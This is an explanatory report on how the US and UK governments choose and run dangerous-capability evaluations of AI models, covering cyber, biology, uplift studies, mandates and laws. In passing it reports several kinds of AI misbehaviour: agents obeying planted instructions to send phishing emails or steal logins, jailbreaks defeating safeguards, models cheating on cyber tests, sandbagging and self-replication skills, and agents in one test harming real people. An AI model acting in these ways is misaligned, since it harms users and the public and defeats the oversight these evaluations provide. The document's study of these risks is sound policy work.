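# How national risk priorities determine which dangerous AI capabilities get evaluated

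## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how does a government bring one about?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, either through misuse or by acting on its own. These evaluations typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems (cyber offence), and whether it has the skills it would need to escape human oversight. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Since November 2023, several governments have run them too, mostly through small technical bodies originally called "AI safety institutes".

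Governments also publish strategies, laws and mandates that name the AI risks they care about, but those risks may not be the ones that get tested. A risk can be a top priority in a national strategy and have no test, while another has a test mainly because it was easy to build. Which risks get tested depends largely on what tests can measure and what a government needs before it can have one.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

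The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together ten government bodies that work on testing methods. Its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes capability evaluations as tests of how well a model performs certain tasks. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. In a safeguard test, people attack the protections a developer has built around a model to find weak points.

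The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a simple capability evaluation in biology and chemistry. Its staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models now exceed the expert score by up to 60%.

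Whether a chatbot admits to being a chatbot depends on its propensity, since any model is able to write the words. For AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, researchers collected 3,152 questions that real people would use to find out whether they were talking to a machine, and put them to 17 text models. When asked directly, the models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases. Adding the line "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions lowered the rates to between 3% and 27%. A propensity score therefore applies to a model in a particular situation and may not carry over to another.

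A natural way to measure safeguards is by the effort needed to break them. UK AISI found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took forty times as much expert effort to break as the other. Its testers also found a way past the protections of every system they tested. Evaluators can learn little from such results about what a model could do without its protections. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and alter them to remove the protections.

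### The main forms of test

Question sets are the cheapest form of evaluation. Testers give a model hundreds of questions, and a program, often another AI model, marks the answers. Testers can use the same set on every new model, which makes comparison easy. But a model that can answer questions about a task may not be able to carry it out, and a set stops being useful once the best models all score near the top or have been trained on the questions.

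In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and works through a multi-step problem by itself. Many cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text. UK AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the hardest tasks typically require ten years of professional experience.

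Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, combine such problems into a whole attack. UK AISI describes one range, "The Last Ones", in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In results from May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result does not show that the model could complete a similar attack on a well-defended company.

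Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, usually by randomly assigning volunteers to one group or the other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate reverse genetics, a set of methods virologists use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only ordinary internet access, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

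A lighter version of an uplift study has participants write a plan without carrying it out. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Testing whether the same people could carry out the protocol would require a laboratory. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know about misuse, but their methods are still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST published its first public draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026.

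### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing power. It matters because failure is weaker evidence than success. Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it refused, or because it had a poor prompt, missing tools or too little time. A score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's capability.

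Limits on computing power can make the gap large. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model may use on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers raised the cap and measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes in 80% of attempts. One recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to around four hours at 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens. In an earlier study on simulated networks, AISI researchers found gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

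More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written, as it can in cyber offence. It does not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget.

UK AISI acknowledges that its testers often cannot retrain a model for the task (fine-tuning), do not use the maximum computing power and do not always build special software around the model. A determined attacker with an open-weight model might do all three.

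The lower-bound rule has two qualifications. First, it holds only if the score is not inflated. Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can also inflate a score by refining their prompts on the same questions they later report. The Network advises them to tune on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and to report only on the rest. Second, a lower bound on capability in a test is not a lower bound on harm in the world, where defenders, costs and practical obstacles can limit what a capable model does.

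### The institutes and their powers

The UK and the US announced the first institutes at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office followed in early 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In May 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of such bodies at a summit in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. US agencies now use "super intelligence"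 as their term for AI. The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when its members also confirmed a change of mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

Government AI bodies with similar names have very different legal powers. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who count the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with very little regulatory authority. Governments set these up as technical bodies to do research and help write standards. The American institute had no law of its own, and in October 2024 leading AI companies were still urging Congress to pass one. The EU, by contrast, had a law that places duties on developers, the AI Act, and gave the AI Office the job of enforcing it.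 *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

An institute without such powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Critics worry that this compromises its independence, according to Iyer. It also gives companies a say in what the institute can test.

### Three ways to bring a test about

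A government can run the test itself. UK AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, with its own staff and largely its own tasks. Running its own tests gives a government the most control over what it measures and lets it use secret information about weapons that no company should hold, but it has to employ the experts.

A government can pay someone else to build or run the test. In November 2024 UK AISI opened a bounty programme for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It had earlier funded Epoch AI, a research group, to ask AI researchers how to measure a model's ability to automate their work. A government can also obtain tests through partnerships. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI, a company, built to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

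A government can instead require developers to do the testing, an approach used mainly in Europe. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for evaluations with internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, from the research organisation RAND, is written partly for these developers. A legal requirement moves most of the cost to the companies and removes the problem of access, since developers already have their own models. But developers are then assessing their own models, and the government still needs people who can tell a good test from a weak one.

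### From a named risk to a test

Whichever way a government chooses, it starts from the wording of a strategy or law, which can rarely be tested directly. For example, UK AISI breaks "loss of control" down into skills a model would need to evade control, such as copying itself to other computers or deliberately doing badly on a test. On UK AISI's self-replication tasks, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If nobody breaks a risk down into measurable parts like these, it doesn't get evaluated.

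The next step is to write a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. The choice of test depends on this description. A study with novices makes sense if the worry is an untrained person growing a virus, but a threat from a skilled state laboratory calls for much harder questions and different volunteers. Risks with no agreed path to harm are at a disadvantage at this stage. So are risks whose tests a machine cannot score, because, as the Network warns, automation creates pressure to choose tests that are easy to mark.

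Evaluations also need money and staff. UK AISI estimated that the model fees for one 100-million-token run on a cyber range were about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, so ten runs cost less than $1,000 once experts have built the range. Eight weeks of supervised laboratory work for 153 people costs far more. Staff are scarce because public institutes compete for them with far richer companies. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a result would inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper work is worthwhile. The advice is sensible, but evaluators who follow it will not run deeper tests for a danger that light tests cannot detect.

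Even a test with funding and staff can be blocked by a lack of access to the model. UK AISI tests models through an interface that developers provide, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those the public gets. If the safeguards stay on, a test of weapons knowledge may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it knows. In the US, CSIS reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, spoke in 2024 of "commitments" from all the leading developers, which are weaker than a right of access. Testers don't need permission to evaluate open-weight models, but the public gets those models at the same time as they do.

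A government also needs a threshold, the level at which a model counts as dangerous enough to require action. Without one, it can test for a risk for years and never act on the results. This threshold is different from an expert baseline and from the computing thresholds in some laws, which determine which models fall under the rules by the amount of computing power used in training. Models passed the biologists' score in early 2024, but that did not establish what a minister or a company should do next.

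Finally, a government has to choose what to publish and what to keep secret. Until its report of December 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report left out the names of the models and the details of the riskiest tasks. There is good reason to withhold some material, since published weapons questions could help an attacker or leak into the next model's training data. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute asks evaluators to keep such sensitive material to themselves but publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. If a government publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which risks it tests in secret and which it does not test at all, so any comparison of priorities with tests has to rely on what governments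 make public.

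## What does the United States test?

The US government's public testing covers hacking far more than any other dangerous AI capability. CAISI, its AI evaluation centre, publishes cyber scores for Chinese models, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the security agencies to build a second, classified cyber test. Federal bodies also work on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but they publish few results. No federal law requires developers to submit models for testing.

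### The priorities as written

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set CAISI's mandate in June 2025, when he announced that it would replace the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the word favours dangers that testers can already show in a model, such as hacking, over those that depend on what later models might do, such as loss of control. The mandate does not forbid work on other risks, because "such as" leaves the list open.

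Most of CAISI's remaining evaluation duties concern foreign models. It compares American systems with those of "adversaries", tracks the adoption of foreign AI and assesses the state of international competition. It also looks for security flaws in adversaries' models, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that an outsider can trigger), and for "malign foreign influence".

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added seventeen tasks, ranging from measurement science and voluntary standards to national security evaluations. One unusually specific task is for CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this task in a letter to Lutnick.

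### The teams and their work

CAISSI had six teams in September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Four test models. The other two, Applied Systems and Partnerships, work mainly on measurement methods, guidelines and agreements with companies. The table lists the risks alongside the teams.

| Risk or priority | Team | Work that NIST lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber | Tests of finding software flaws, writing exploits and automating cyber work |
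| Biological and chemical weapons | Chem/Bio | Tests of computational biology and chemistry, including the design of biological molecules |
| US and foreign capabilities | Frontier Assessment | Tests of general capability, pre-deployment tests with developers, reports for government |
| Security flaws in AI systems | Agent Security | Tests of agent hijacking, data poisoning, jailbreaking and reward hacking |
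| Foreign political influence | None named | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None named | None |
| Loss of control | None named | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None named | None |

A risk without a named team may still get some testing. The Frontier Assessment team studies general capabilities "and their national security consequences", which could cover almost anything. Reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, also bears on loss of control. CAISSI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But CAISSI has not publicly named a team whose job is to test whether a model could escape human oversight.

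CAISI has little money for such a wide mandate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the agency's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

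### Access to American models

CAISI can test American models before release only because their developers agree to it. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, under the Biden administration. These gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for publishing the results. In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

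According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without giving a reason.

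Staff from other agencies join these evaluations through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The government founded it in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI has no nuclear team, so nuclear risk enters federal testing through the taskforce. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, whose experts can work with weapons information that CAISI's civilian staff mostly cannot use. NIST said the taskforce would run joint risk assessments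 and red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it has published no nuclear results among its model evaluations.

It is hard to tell how much the tests of American models have influenced anyone. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISSI's work, because developers choose what to include and CAISSI may report only inside government.

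### Published tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers have no such agreements with CAISI, but many of them publish their models' parameters. The centre downloads these and runs the models on its own servers. Most of what the public knows about American government testing comes from the centre's reports on these models.

The first, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also describes a security test in which malicious instructions were planted in material that AI agents would read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow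 these instructions, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or stole login details. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre therefore uses these evaluations both to measure danger and to track who is ahead in a commercial and political contest. These purposes can require different tests. For example, the DeepSeek report covers the cost of running a model and its number of downloads, which matter for competition but are not dangerous capabilities.

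CAISSI's method for measuring a national lead shows the same mixture. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, the centre adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of different difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

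where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISSI fits these values to all the test results and converts capability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the Chinese model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, a gap that works out at roughly 14 times the odds.

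CAISI concluded from these scores that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested about two. The difference is a good argument for independent testing, since CAISI used some tasks that no developer could have trained on and chose its full set of tests before it saw the results. But the eight-month estimate doesn't measure danger, because the method gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so hacking makes up only a fifth of the score.

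On the one cyber benchmark, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI ran that benchmark with a limit of one million "weighted" tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might well get better results from V4 Pro.

In July 2026, NIST published a fuller evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), of a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released the month before. One of its two cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit at 16 stages, the most serious of which is running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%. On the other benchmark, a set of 285 capture-the-flag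 exercises, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, GPT-5.5 71% and Mythos Preview 66%.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from December 2025, but comparable in cyber capabilities to one from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. The overall figure alone understates how close the model has come to American models in the field that CAISI's sponsors worry about most.

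The safeguard results depended heavily on how testers worded the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI did not retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the tests show only what an attacker can achieve through prompting alone.

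In biology, the assessment measured only safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The graders scored whether it complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the result does not show how much the model could help someone build a weapon. The other published evaluations of Chinese models include general science questions, but they also give no score for dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, although the mandate covers both kinds of weapon as well as cyber attacks. CAISI may well have such scores and keep them secret for good reason.

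The United States' public work on biology and chemistry is mostly about methods and partnerships, such as DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It is meant for evaluators and does not commit any agency to running a study.

CAISI's two most recent evaluations of Chinese models concentrate on cyber. CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a week after its release. On "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the leading models did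 so on 20 on average.

On 17 September 2026 CAISSI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model in cyber. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported separate tests at Anthropic, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in the comparison, but its result fits CAISSI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help to build exploits.

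### Tests of political narratives

Early on, CAISI also tested whether Chinese models repeat their government's political positions. This is a test of propensity rather than capability. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The centre then expanded the question set and put it to another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in four languages. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that used the model only in English would therefore see little of this agreement. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, treats the agreement rate as a measure of censorship.

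No such test appears in the published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Khanna complained about this in August 2026 and asked Lutnick whether CAISSI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The test was already missing from the V4 Pro evaluation, published on 1 May, before the White House reportedly restricted the centre's publications in June. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed "measuring foreign political bias in models" among the centre's projects, but the team descriptions of September 2026 do not include it. CAISSI may still run the test privately. If it has stopped, it did so within about a year of a specific instruction from the White House to run it.

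### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a second route for testing alongside CAISI. Section 2, on defence, gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It also has the Treasury form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

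Section 3 of the order contains the testing provisions. Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director has a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

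The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

Under clause (b), a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure, and the public might get it later still. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

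Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorize any compulsory licence or clearance before release. Under section 4, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The last section provides no new money.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the problem. Still, a government that wanted a working process within 60 days had reason to begin with cyber offence, because automatic tests work best there and the evidence of danger is strongest.

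### What has happened since June 2026

The White House finished its AI framework by the deadline, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that the framework covers hacking capabilities. But the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot judge how high the threshold is or which models it covers.

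The government can also hold back a model outside the voluntary process. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Clause (c) limits only section 3 of the order and does not affect these powers. CAISSI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. A developer that fears this kind of intervention has a reason to join the voluntary scheme, whatever the order's wording about licences.

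It is unclear whether CAISSI may still publish. On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the report and said that testing would continue. A White House spokeswoman's comment to the *Journal* did not address the pause. On 26 June the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible".

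CAISI is still publishing evaluations, and any pause for Chinese models was short. NIST (2026) posted a summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment dated 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s report, and the evaluations of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed in July and September. No official has said publicly whether the instruction existed or whether anyone withdrew it.

The pause made little publicly visible difference to the testing of American models. In NIST's list of the centre's publications, the last evaluation focused on an American model is a joint test with the UK from 2024. Since then, American models have appeared in the centre's reports as points of comparison for Chinese ones.

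### What the law requires

The binding rules come from the states, and they put the work on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the results and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

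- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item is loss of control, which neither Lutnick's mandate nor the 2026 order mentions. A large developer in California must therefore explain publicly how it assesses a risk for which CAISI has no named team. But the state neither runs nor prescribes tests, so a developer can comply with a weak test if it describes the test honestly.

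New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws could lose force if Congress acts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

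At the federal level, companies have so far only made promises. Six signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISSI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

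## What does the United Kingdom test?

The UK government publishes test results for a wider range of dangerous AI capabilities than the US government does. UK AISI tests models on cyber offence, chemistry and biology, and autonomy and loss of control. It also studies safeguards, persuasion and emotional dependence. UK AISI updates its cyber offence results most often, but in several other fields the latest public figures come from models released before November 2025.

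### The remit after the change of name

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both safety and security in scope. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "security" would replace "safety" in the institute's name.

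The main addition was crime. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly on AI-generated images of child abuse. The release said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

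The institute's remit still included loss of control, though the press release did not mention it. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

Two research organisations objected. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", days after declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now saw a move towards using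 frontier AI in defence, where the models' own security flaws could become a threat.

The government replied that little had changed. Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The institute's account of its tests from November 2024 supports his first point, since it lists the same broad fields as later reports. But the critics also worried about what the institute would leave out in future, and the press release confirmed their fear about bias.

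The new priority on crime has led to few public tests so far. In early 2026, UK AISI published a method for measuring how much text models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Its list of publications includes a December 2025 article on preventing the creation and spread of child abuse images, but no scores for models. A direct test would be difficult because it could produce illegal images.

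### Cyber offence

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber set. These tasks suit someone with one to three years of experience in the field. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them, and one had solved its first expert-level tasks, according to the AISI trends report.

Two weeks of elicitation work on one leading model raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens needed before.

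In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A later version of Mythos completed every simulated attack UK AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

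### The lag of open-weight models

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber offence. The lag is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open-weight model with a similar score. Defenders can use it to estimate how long they have before a capability becomes available without safeguards and can't be withdrawn.

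AISI tested two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, only eight of them at expert level, and allowed five attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran the models on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
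|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but V4-Pro falls outside it on the simulated network. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it about four months behind in cyber, which makes the low end of the range more credible.

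The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again.

UK AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It treats the simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model that gets stuck may be bad at hacking or just bad at long plans. The estimate also covers only past lags. Neither open-weight model matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, whose gains were among the largest the institute had seen, so the study could not estimate how long open-weight models would take to catch up with them.

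### The pause in cyber testing

On 4 August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, after a pause of about eight weeks, it announced that it could resume most of its testing.

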